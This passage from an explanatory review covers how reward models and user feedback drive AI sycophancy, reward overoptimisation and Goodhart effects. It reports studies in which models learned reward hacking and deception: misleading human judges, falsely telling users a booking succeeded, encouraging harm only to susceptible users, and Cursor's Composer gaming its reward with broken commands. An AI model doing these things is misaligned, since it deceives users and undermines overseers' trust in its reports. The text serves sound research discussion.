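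The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest, and slightly higher for the "Are you sure?" challenges. The corrections scored higher on most prompts, and the theory predicts that pressure will make a chatbot more accurate on those.

To test that prediction, the researchers divided the prompts by whether the scores favoured agreement. They then had a different chatbot, trained on example answers but not yet on preferences, write N answers to each prompt, and kept the answer with the highest score. As N grew, the selected answers became more sycophantic on the prompts where the scores favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others. The same chatbot was also more sycophantic overall after RLHF, but this comparison covers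 only one pair of models.

The best-of-N result partly follows from the test's design, because the same reward model both measured the lean and picked the answers. The result does show that a lean measured on one model's answers carries over to another's, which wasn't guaranteed. But the tests start from finished reward models and don't measure B among human raters, so support for the link between raters and scores must come from the theory and from audits like the one by Sharma and colleagues.

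The 30–40% figure may also include some preference for style. An instruction to support the user probably makes answers warmer and more confident, and Shapira and colleagues did not control for length or sentiment. Agreeing with the user is also not always a mistake in this test set. For example, in one prompt the user asks for the chatbot's favourite colour and guesses blue.

If raters lean different ways on different questions, an average can be misleading. Suppose they prefer agreement 60–40 on 35% of questions and the correct answer 60–40 on the other 65%, and the chatbot starts out agreeing with false beliefs 30% of the time on all of them. Its average rate of agreement falls to 28% at β = 1, returns to 30% at β = 5 and rises to 34% at β = 10. The average changes little, but by β = 10 the chatbot agrees with false beliefs 96% of the time on the questions where raters prefer agreement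 and hardly ever on the others. The small average changes that Yang and colleagues measured in open models could conceal a pattern like this, though averages alone can't show whether they do.

### A penalty for agreement

The same mathematics suggests a correction. Shapira and colleagues look for the model closest to the ordinary RLHF result among all those that are no more sycophantic than the starting model. There is exactly one, and a developer could in principle reach it by subtracting a penalty λ from the score of every answer that agrees with a false belief:

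λ = max(0, (1/β) × ln(m₁/m₀))

In the worked example, λ is 0.41 when raters lean towards agreement. This exactly cancels the lean, so the chatbot stays at 30% however strong the pressure. When raters lean towards the correct answer, λ is zero and training goes ahead as usual. The penalty stops training from making sycophancy worse, but it doesn't remove the sycophancy the model started with.

Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so Shapira and colleagues also describe a version with one penalty for all prompts. In either version, the developer has to detect whether an answer agrees with the user, which is difficult when the user's opinion is only implied. The model might also learn to exploit the detector's mistakes, as it does the reward model's. And the penalty should apply only when the user is wrong, a distinction that Fein and colleagues had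 difficulty making when they tried to remove faulty agreement from reward models.

Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who subtracted a similar agreement signal from the reward and reduced sycophancy in best-of-N selection. It remains to be shown that the smallest sufficient penalty preserves more of the benefits of RLHF than a cruder one.

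### Faster search for the wrong target

Lo and Zhao (2026) reach a related conclusion in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* about AI systems that search for their own improvements. They model a system's behaviour as the probability that it chooses one of two actions. The best probability depends on the environment, and in their main example it changes from 0.4 to 0.6, so the system has to adapt. In each round, the system tries n variants, each of which moves a random part of the way towards a target. An evaluator keeps the variant closest to the target, and learning then closes a fixed fraction of the remaining distance.

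Their Theorem 5 covers an evaluator with the wrong target. The system approaches that target at the same long-run rate as it would have approached the right one, and trying more variants raises the rate. By the evaluator's measure, the system improves until almost no further improvement is possible, but its true loss settles at a level that depends only on how far the wrong target is from the right one.

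Under the theorem, a system with a wrong target can still end up better than it began, or it can end up worse. Lo and Zhao measure loss as the growth that a population gives up by not behaving in the best way. In their example, the correct target is 0.6, and a system still at 0.4 has a loss of 0.081. Moving to a target of 0.7 reduces the loss to 0.023, while moving to 0.3 raises it to 0.192. More search gets the system to its target sooner but doesn't change where it ends up. In simulations with the correct target, trying ten variants per round instead of one cut the time needed to remove 99% of the loss from 6.2 rounds to 3.9. A system with the wrong target gains the same long-run increase in speed. Competition from rivals that already behave correctly can eventually repair the population as a whole, but only slowly if the target is slightly wrong.

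In this model, the system stops at the target, so its final error is exactly as large as the evaluator's. In the sycophancy example, the reward for agreement has no such stopping point. More agreement always scores higher, so a 60–40 preference can end in 96% agreement. A small human error is therefore most likely to grow when the surrogate rewards a behaviour without limit and only the drift penalty limits that behaviour.

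### Goodhart's law

Both results relate to Goodhart's law. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) gives the usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) traces the idea to Goodhart (1975) and Strathern (1997) and applies it to reward models.

In the worked example, though, the measure was bad from the start because raters preferred the false answer, and an audit could have found this before training. Goodhart's law also covers a case that is harder to detect, in which a measure works well on ordinary answers but fails on those that score highest. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example with three possible answers to one prompt.

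| Answer | Starting probability | True acceptability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The reward looks sensible on the answers the model usually writes, since A is better than B and scores higher. C is the worst answer and has the highest score, but it is so rare that a random sample might miss it. Under the exponential formula, average acceptability rises from 0.74 to about 0.86 at β = 30, as A displaces B. It then falls to 0.65 at β = 160 and 0.43 at β = 300, as C displaces A. (The values of β are large only because the rewards are so close together.) A developer who stopped at moderate pressure would conclude, correctly for that pressure, that the reward model worked. Experiments with simulated raters have found the same rise and fall in true quality.

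Whether true quality eventually falls depends on how the errors are distributed. *Take Goodhart Seriously* describes a result in which strong optimisation becomes useless, and then harmful, as extreme gaps between the measure and the real goal become more common relative to extreme values of the goal itself. A reward model with many small errors may therefore be safer to optimise than one that is almost always right but occasionally gives a terrible answer a very high score. Average accuracy on a test set doesn't distinguish between them.

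In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove, under their own assumptions, that a sufficiently capable system that maximises a measure will cause a catastrophe unless the measure contains an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. They also prove what they call "Goldilocks' Law": however little information is available, some measure can improve on the present state of affairs if the system's capabilities are limited enough. Neither theorem gives the level of capability at which a particular system would pass from benefit to harm.

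## Do models trained by fallible judges end up worse or better than the judges?

Experiments have produced both results. Some models learned to score well while their answers got worse, or while their wrong answers became harder for people to catch. Others learned from error-prone teachers and outperformed all of them. These results conflict less than they seem to, because some researchers compared the trained model with its starting model and others compared it with its teachers.

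### A score that rises after quality has peaked

In theory, true quality can improve under moderate optimisation pressure and decline under strong pressure. Testing this takes many judgements, which are expensive to buy from people. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its choices between 100,000 pairs of answers, then optimised a version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, against them by reinforcement learning or best-of-N selection. As the pressure increased, the smaller model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

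Simple formulas fit the gold score well. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, then

best-of-N selection: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

Here a reflects how fast quality improves early on, and b how fast the gains erode. In the first formula, quality peaks at d = a/(2b), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. In the second, it falls to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance. The researchers chose the first formula after selecting from up to 1,000 answers, and it still held when they selected from up to 60,000.

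Simple random error in the scores can't explain the fall. If each score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for high scores also selects for noise that happens to raise the score. True quality would then rise more slowly than the score, but it would still rise. For example, if the noise varies as much as the quality does, true quality would rise by half a point, on average, for each extra point of score.

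Gao and colleagues think the decline comes mainly from answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For instance, longer answers may be better among ordinary ones, so the reward model learns to score them higher. Optimisation then produces answers so long that extra length no longer helps, but the reward model still scores them highly. More comparisons and larger reward models reduced the problem. The drift penalty had only the same effect as stopping training early, though this may depend on the settings.

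Later work found the same curve in other training methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits training without a separate reward model, when GPT-4 judges quality. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the pattern as consistent across training methods and model sizes. Developers can slow the decline by collecting fresh feedback and retraining the reward model, but according to the survey, the gains shrink with each round.

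In Gao and colleagues' experiment, though, the gold model is right by definition, so there is no human error to amplify. The experiment shows that training can exploit differences between a reward model and its judges. Researchers need human judges to find out whether training also exploits the judges' own errors.

### More wrong, or more convincing when wrong?

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used human judges on two tasks. In the first, a small open model answered questions about long passages, choosing between the right answer and a tempting wrong one and arguing for its choice. Judges had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the second task, another small model wrote Python programs. Engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to decide whether each program worked, and could run it and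 write their own tests. The judges didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. Judges in a pilot study had written only two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers imitated them by rewarding any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

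| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers that judges approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

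Judges approved more answers after training, but the share of correct answers barely changed. In the first row, the judges ended up less accurate than a coin toss.

A model can lead judges to make more errors by making more mistakes itself or by making its mistakes harder to spot. The last column isolates the second effect, because it covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. By this measure, RLHF made the models more convincing when they were wrong, without making them wrong much more often. For example, if a model got the same 50 questions wrong both times, then at the first row's rates judges would miss about 20 of the wrong answers before training and 33 after.

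The judges put in about as much effort as they had before RLHF. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests afterward. But the arguments for wrong answers had become more consistent, and their invented evidence more believable. The faulty programs had become harder to read, so judges relied more on their own tests, which those programs often passed. As a control, Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. Those models' wrong answers misled people far less often. The models also became more accurate, which the researchers took as a sign that their training code worked.

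Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, have since challenged these findings. They reviewed the code and report major bugs that made the training unrealistic and very easy to exploit. After fixing one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human feedback can give models an incentive to mislead people. One corrected experiment doesn't settle the others, but the figures in the table are now weak evidence unless someone reproduces them with sound code.

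Wen and colleagues' distinction is useful even if their numbers are wrong. A judge who can't spot an error may also report an improvement that hasn't happened, which is a reason to check how researchers measured the more encouraging results.

### Feedback that made a model more truthful

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained GPT-3 on example answers and comparisons from about 40 contractors, and called the result InstructGPT. On tasks such as summarising, where every fact should come from the text supplied, GPT-3 made up information 41% of the time and InstructGPT 21%. Contractors made these ratings too, so InstructGPT could in principle have learned to make up information that is harder to spot. But judges can check a summary against the text, so this probably doesn't explain a drop that large.

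InstructGPT also scored better than GPT-3 on *TruthfulQA* (2021), a test of how often models repeat common human falsehoods. The gain in truthful and informative answers was small but statistically significant, though the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. The contractors may well have believed some of these falsehoods, but training on their feedback didn't make the larger models repeat them more often.

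InstructGPT remained far less truthful than people. On the multiple-choice version of the test, the human baseline was 95%. A simple extrapolation in *TruthfulQA* gives a score of 48% for an InstructGPT model with 10²⁰ parameters, over 500 million times as many as GPT-3. That extrapolation is too long to treat as a forecast, and it is based on models that are now several years old.

These results also can't separate the effect of the contractors' comparisons from that of their example answers, because GPT-3 had trained on neither. The example answers may have had a large effect, since most of the sycophancy in the newer open models that Yang and colleagues studied was present before any preference training.

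### A student that outperforms its teacher

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, compared trained models directly with their teachers. The researchers, all at OpenAI, wanted to know whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and they used a weak model to play the part of the people. They trained the weak model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a stronger model on those labels, mistakes included. They also trained a copy of the strong model on correct labels to see how well it could do. Their main measure was

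share of gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

where each term is an accuracy and the ceiling is the accuracy of the copy trained on correct labels.

In one of their tests, the teacher was AlexNet, an early image classifier that was right 56.6% of the time. A student trained on AlexNet's labels was right 64.2% of the time, and the same student trained on correct labels was right 74.9% of the time. Training on AlexNet's labels therefore closed about 42% of the gap between the teacher and the student trained on correct labels (7.6 of 18.3 points).

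Students almost always outperformed their teachers. On 22 language datasets, a version of GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when it learned from a teacher at the level of GPT-2, a much weaker model. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the weakest teachers, but over 40% when teacher and student were closer in ability. The gains were smallest in reward modelling, the task closest to RLHF, where students learned to predict people's choices between ChatGPT answers and usually recovered about 10% of the gap.

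A strong model can outperform its teacher because it already knows a lot about the task and mainly needs the labels to learn which of its abilities to use. With unlimited data, though, a student that simply fits the labels should end up copying the teacher exactly. Burns and colleagues saw signs of this when the student was much stronger than the teacher. The student's accuracy often rose at first, then started to fall before it had gone through the data once, as it began to learn the teacher's mistakes. To counter this, they rewarded the student for being confident in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the teacher. On the language tasks, for the widest gap between student and teacher, this raised the median share of the performance gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%.

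Human teachers may be harder to outperform than small models, because language models learn from huge amounts of human writing and so may copy human errors more easily. Burns and colleagues give this as one reason their results could be too optimistic. They also didn't test whether a reward model trained this way would stay reliable when another model optimised against it. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) supports part of their account with mathematical bounds and new experiments. It finds that the teacher's quality limits how well the student can do, and that too much training makes the student fit the teacher's errors.

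### How weak players can train a stronger one

Chess offers a test with human teachers and an objective measure of skill. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained small language models on game records from the chess website Lichess. The models learned to predict the next move and never received the rules of chess. One model trained only on players rated up to 1000, and another only on players rated up to 1300. Both reached a rating of about 1500, well above the best players in their data. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not get past 1500.

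Predicting moves isn't enough to produce this gain. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model that perfectly copies the players' mix of moves can't beat the best of them, because it makes their blunders as often as they do on average. The gain came from the way the model chose its moves after training. Programmers can make a language model favour its likeliest outputs by lowering a setting called temperature, T. A move that had probability p then gets a probability proportional to

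p^(1/T)

so at a low temperature the model almost always plays the move it considers most likely. In effect, it takes a vote among the players it learned from.

Suppose 40% of players find the best move in some position. If their mistakes are scattered, the other 60% might split evenly among six weaker moves. If they share a mistake, 45% might choose the same tempting capture, and the last 15% might split evenly among three others. The table shows how often the model would play the best move.

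| Temperature (T) | Scattered mistakes | Shared mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 43% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 38% |
| 0.1 | nearly 100% | 24% |
| close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

Individual players find the best move equally often in both columns. When their mistakes are scattered, the best move gets more votes than any single mistake, even though most players miss it. When they share a mistake, the tempting capture gets the most votes, and the model plays it more often than the players did. Lowering the temperature has much the same effect as raising the optimisation pressure in RLHF.

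The experiment fits the explanation that voting mainly removes occasional blunders. When the researchers lowered the temperature from 1 to almost zero, the model trained on games by players rated up to 1000 chose the best move, as judged by the chess program Stockfish, 29.6% of the time instead of 22.6%. Its estimated chance of winning rose by about two percentage points per move on average, and most of the benefit came from a small share of positions.

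Zhang and colleagues think the third model failed because stronger players' moves are less varied. They suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like a 1500 player who makes scattered mistakes, but that a 1500 player doesn't resemble a 2000 player in this way. The gap between 1500 and 2000 may come mostly from mistakes that all 1500 players make, which a vote can't correct. Moves did become less varied as the rating limit rose, but the researchers could measure this only in common positions, and comparing three datasets can't prove that it caused the failure.

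Pooling can also combine different strengths. Zhang and colleagues prove that a model can outperform all its teachers if each is reliable on some questions and guesses at random on the rest. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists error removal, skill selection and skill generalisation as ways a model can surpass the sources of its data. In the paper's experiments with simulated experts, several kinds of diversity in the data helped. The chess result, however, shows only error removal, and Zhang and colleagues say it is no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

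### What explains the opposite results

The evidence is clearest on the type of error, because Burns and colleagues varied it while keeping the teacher's accuracy the same. The student became much more accurate than its labels when the teacher's errors were random, but hardly more accurate when the errors followed a pattern it could reproduce exactly. When the researchers added random errors to the labels of a teacher with reproducible ones, the student's accuracy recovered only to about what the teacher's had been before the addition. These results agree with the covariance formula of Shapira and colleagues, in which a consistent bias determines the direction of change.

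They also suggest that systematic errors do the most harm when the student can easily learn them. When Burns and colleagues put all the wrong labels on the longest questions, the student picked up the mistake quickly. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) analyses teachers that rely on misleading cues, which go with the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. In its mathematical model, a student inherits less from the teacher when the two represent those cues differently. Raters' errors may therefore carry over easily to language models, which have learned from so much human writing.

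Stronger optimisation helped or hurt depending on the kind of errors involved. In chess, a lower temperature improved play because most of the players' mistakes were scattered. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, more optimisation improved the answers until the model was producing kinds of answer that the reward model scored wrongly. Burns and colleagues' student models likewise moved towards the correct answers early in training and towards their teacher's mistakes later. The training score rises both before and after this change, so a developer can't use it to tell when the change happens.

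The judges' time and skill probably matter too, but the evidence for this is weaker. Ouyang and colleagues chose contractors who did well on a screening test, gave them detailed instructions and answered their questions. Wen and colleagues gave readers three minutes with a passage of about 5,000 tokens, or word fragments. Most people would need around a quarter of an hour to read that much, so the readers must often have judged the argument without having read the evidence. But the two experiments differed in many other ways, and neither varied the judges' time or skill to measure the effect. One of Wen and colleagues' reward models learned from judges with no time limit, and in the disputed results the model trained on it still became more convincing when it was wrong.

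## What happens when a chatbot is trained on its users' reactions?

Paid raters mostly judge answers that don't affect their own lives, while users react to answers about their own health, work and relationships. Users also do it for free, and in far larger numbers than a company could hire. Several companies have trained chatbots on these reactions or used them to choose between versions. The reactions have exposed real faults, but they also seem to have made some chatbots more flattering. In simulations, models trained this way learned to lie to users who couldn't check the answers.

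### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI, the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In response, the company changed the chatbot's standing instructions on Sunday 27 April and began to restore the previous version the next day.

The update combined several changes, including new ways to use people's feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says the new thumbs-up and thumbs-down reward probably increased the sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI calls this an early assessment and describes no experiment that removed one change at a time, so the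 thumbs reward may have been the main cause or only one of several.

A modest change in the weights can be enough to reverse what training rewards. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest reply one point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering reply two points higher. With 20% of the weight on thumbs, the honest reply leads by 0.4 points (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2). With 40%, the flattering reply leads by 0.2. Users like flattery no more than before, but the combined reward now favours it, and strong optimisation pressure can turn a small lead into a large change in behaviour. (These numbers are invented, as OpenAI's account doesn't give the real weights.)

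OpenAI's tests before the launch didn't catch the problem. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, even though its published rules discourage it. The company decided to launch because users had responded well, and later called that decision wrong. The user trial was also a weak check on the thumbs reward because thumbs ratings were one of the things it measured, so a model that had learned to please people at the expense of honesty would do well on both the reward and the trial.

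Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems in a model as grounds for blocking a launch, even when trials with users look good. It also promised tests for sycophancy, more weight on hands-on testing and, in some cases, an early trial for volunteers. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give users' long-term satisfaction much more weight. Neither statement commits the company to dropping thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward.

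### Return visits as a measure of success

Whether a longer view helps depends on how the company measures satisfaction. Daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of ChatGPT's success, according to the technology news site The Decoder, which summarised the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). In trials before the April update, a version labelled "HH" internally came out ahead because its users returned more often. Return visits cover a longer period than a thumbs-up but, as with the worried son in the warfarin example, they don't show whether the chatbot helped.

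In this account, OpenAI used return visits to choose between versions of the model, not necessarily as a reward during training. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but The Decoder reports that the team responsible for the chatbot's tone found HH too sycophantic and advised against releasing it.

The April reward can't explain all of ChatGPT's sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's leaders began to receive puzzling emails in March from people who felt ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. According to The Decoder, the March version that OpenAI restored also had problems with sycophancy.

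### What people reward in live tests

OpenAI's account does not show what a reward for user reactions does on its own. Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta tested this on real users in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025). Users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach a heart to a reply, and they do so for about one reply in a thousand. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which replies would get a heart. They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The rewards for helpfulness and safety had weights of 0.7 and 0.3 in all three versions, but the weight on predicted hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

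In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, the smaller weight on hearts raised the rate of hearts by 9.7% and the larger one by 28%. The most visible change was a more positive, bubbly tone. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell, according to reward models trained on paid annotators' judgements. The larger weight lowered helpfulness more, while safety fell by a similar amount in both versions. Han and colleagues consider the smaller weight a reasonable balance.

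If one reply in a thousand gets a heart, a 28% rise means about three more hearts per 10,000 replies, but training that changes a chatbot's general tone affects many more conversations. The few people who give hearts therefore strongly influence what everyone else reads, and other users may want different things from the chatbot. Han and colleagues found that hearts tended to be more common in conversations about personal writing, recommendations and bonding with the AI.

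The hearts also contained systematic errors. People rarely give one to a chatbot that refuses a request, so the reward model penalised some correct refusals, and filtering the training data did little to fix this. Users also often gave hearts when saying a warm goodbye. When the researchers optimised the model too strongly for hearts, it began to repeat closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

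Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they correlate with longer use. Users whose share of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. This link may not be causal, since people who already like a chatbot may be more likely both to give hearts and to return.

Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, used engagement as the reward on Chai, an app whose chatbots play friends, mentors and fictional characters. In the simplest version, they trained the reward model to predict whether the user would send another message. A conversation with ten replies so gave nine examples of success and one of failure, whatever the last reply contained. The app then used best-of-N selection to pick each reply.

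Irvine and colleagues used a reward model trained on 24 million logged replies to choose each chatbot reply from four candidates, which made conversations about 50% longer. Their best system made conversations up to 70% longer and raised user retention by more than 30%, compared with the same chatbot without a reward model. Longer conversations may be close to what users of an entertainment app want. But the researchers assessed the chatbots by conversation length, star ratings, retention and how often users asked for a different reply, which don't show whether people were better off.

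The two signals distort behaviour in opposite directions. Meta's users rewarded friendly goodbyes, so the model said goodbye too often. Under Chai's label, an answer that solves someone's problem and lets them leave counts as a failure.

### Does a warmer chatbot make more mistakes?

Training on users' heart reactions pushed Meta's model towards a warmer tone. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether warmth alone affects accuracy. They rewrote chatbots' replies from real conversations with people in a warmer style, while trying to keep the content the same. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies.

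The researchers tested the models on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine. The original models were wrong between 4% and 35% of the time, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.43 percentage points on average, although the abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points. The gap between warm and original models was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 11 points when the user expressed a false belief.

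Any training can damage a model, so the researchers also trained three of the five models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Across test conditions, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest scored lower on knowledge. Warm training apparently left most of the models' knowledge intact but made them use it less reliably in conversation.

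Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth and accommodation go together in human writing, because people who want to seem kind often avoid contradicting each other. A model that learns to sound warm may also learn to avoid contradicting people. If so, user feedback that rewards warmth could reduce accuracy even if nobody ever rewarded a false answer. Han and colleagues provide evidence that reactions can make a chatbot's tone warmer, and Ibrahim and colleagues provide evidence that a warmer style can reduce accuracy, but neither experiment tested the whole sequence from people's reactions to factual errors. In the preprint of the warmth study, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) point out that the trade-off appeared without any explicit feedback or preference training.

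The warm and cold replies may also have differed in ways other than warmth. Still, the results fit the argument in *Tool or Companion* (Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira, 2026) that training that rewards perceived warmth and empathy leads chatbots to validate people too readily. The paper bases this argument on earlier research and offers no new data.

### When only a few users can be misled

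The harms described so far come from what users reward on average. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, found that a model can also learn to behave badly with a small minority of users and well with everyone else. Language models played the users and gave the feedback in place of real people, and the researchers repeatedly trained a small Llama model on the conversations rated especially good or bad.

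In one task, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. The simulated user couldn't see the failure and tended to react badly to news of an error, so the model learned to claim that the booking had worked. In therapy-style conversations, it learned to encourage drug use or violence when the user wanted approval for it. The starting model had gone through safety training and almost never behaved this way, but harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

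The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated therapy users susceptible to this kind of encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving the other 98% suitable advice.

A small calculation with invented figures shows why so few users can be enough. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and they approve of good advice 20% of the time and of harmful encouragement 90% of the time. The other users approve of good advice 80% of the time and of harmful encouragement 10% of the time.

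| What the model does | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Gives everyone good advice | 78.8% |
| Gives everyone harmful encouragement | 11.6% |
| Encourages only the susceptible users | 80.2% |

Targeting raises average approval by 1.4 points, so it would look like a slight improvement in a trial with users. Pooling many people's judgements protects against a minority's errors only if everyone gets the same answer. If a model can tell users apart, it can learn a different answer for each group. This is less of a risk with paid raters, as Williams and colleagues note, because the model usually has no information about who will grade it.

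Adding standard safety data to the training set hardly reduced harmful behaviour in the therapy task, even when that data made up 75% of the set. Using another AI model to discard harmful conversations often helped, but in the booking task it led the chatbot to stop lying about the booking and instead try to talk the user out of the trip. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little change, and none when only 2% of users were susceptible.

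These results show what a model can learn if some users react this way, but don't measure how many real users do. The researchers built the susceptible users themselves, and they call part of their setup unrealistic. They cite Wen and colleagues' disputed experiment on misleading answers as evidence from real people.

### Training for sales, votes and attention

Companies may also train models to win over an audience. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 different characters who compared pairs of messages, and the researchers trained each model on the message that the majority preferred. GPT-4o then checked the messages for problems such as claims that contradicted the source material. The table shows the share of messages that it flagged before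 and after training with one method, in which the model also learned to predict the reasons that the characters gave.

| Problem | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.91% → 1.27% | 2.28% → 2.60% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | 5.70% → 7.23% | 5.08% → 6.41% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaign statements | 26.69% → 29.87% | 23.02% → 24.97% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.66% → 4.79% | 7.78% → 5.53% |
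| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in social media posts | 1.60% → 1.86% | 0.98% → 1.37% |

Most of the rates rose, even though the researchers had instructed the models to stay truthful. Many of the increases were small in absolute terms. The 188.6% rise in disinformation reported in the abstract, for example, was from 1.66% to 4.79% of Qwen's posts. Llama's posts contained less disinformation after training, although its simulated audience preferred them to the old ones.

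The abstract also pairs a 4.9-point gain in votes with 22.3% more disinformation, but the gain came from Llama and the increase from Qwen. When Qwen was trained with the simpler method, which used only the audience's choices, its success in sales improved by just 0.08 percentage points, while its rate of misrepresentation rose from 0.91% to 1.43%. The models may therefore have become less truthful because they learned a more enthusiastic style that contained more invented details, rather than because deception won people over.

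El and Zou did one check with real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons. So training made the model's writing more appealing to real readers as well as simulated ones, at least for sales. The check doesn't show whether false claims contributed to the added appeal.

### Faults that users find

Developers have good reasons to want this feedback anyway. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Han and colleagues argue that paid annotators follow guidelines written by researchers, so they may not share the priorities of the people who use a chatbot. User feedback also helped OpenAI recognise the fault in its April update within days. The same kind of evidence had supported the launch, but it became more informative once many more people were using the product and could describe what was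 wrong.

Some of the most encouraging results come from programming. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the software company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on live reactions from users. Daily Dose of DS, a machine learning course site, dates the paper to March 2026. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's work with the current version and converts their responses into rewards. It then updates the model, tests it for serious regressions and releases the new version if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours. Older methods train the model on simulated programming tasks, but Jackson and colleagues say that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it.

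In trials with users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in people's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and responses came 10.3% faster. These are the company's own figures and the gains are modest, but a programmer who keeps an edit has usually had some chance to see whether it works. Kept edits are therefore a closer proxy for the real goal than hearts on comforting replies.

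Composer still found ways to exploit the reward. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model wrote a broken tool command, such as a command to read a file, so the model learned to avoid bad scores by issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting broken commands as failures. Later, Composer began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the reward after noticing that the rate of edits was falling.

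Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in live use, because people who are trying to finish a job will notice that the model isn't helping. That is convincing for broken commands and missing edits, but less so for flattery, which can please the person who is supposed to report it. Even in programming, most feedback arrives within an hour of an edit, so it would not reflect a bug that appears months later.

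### How sycophantic chatbots are now

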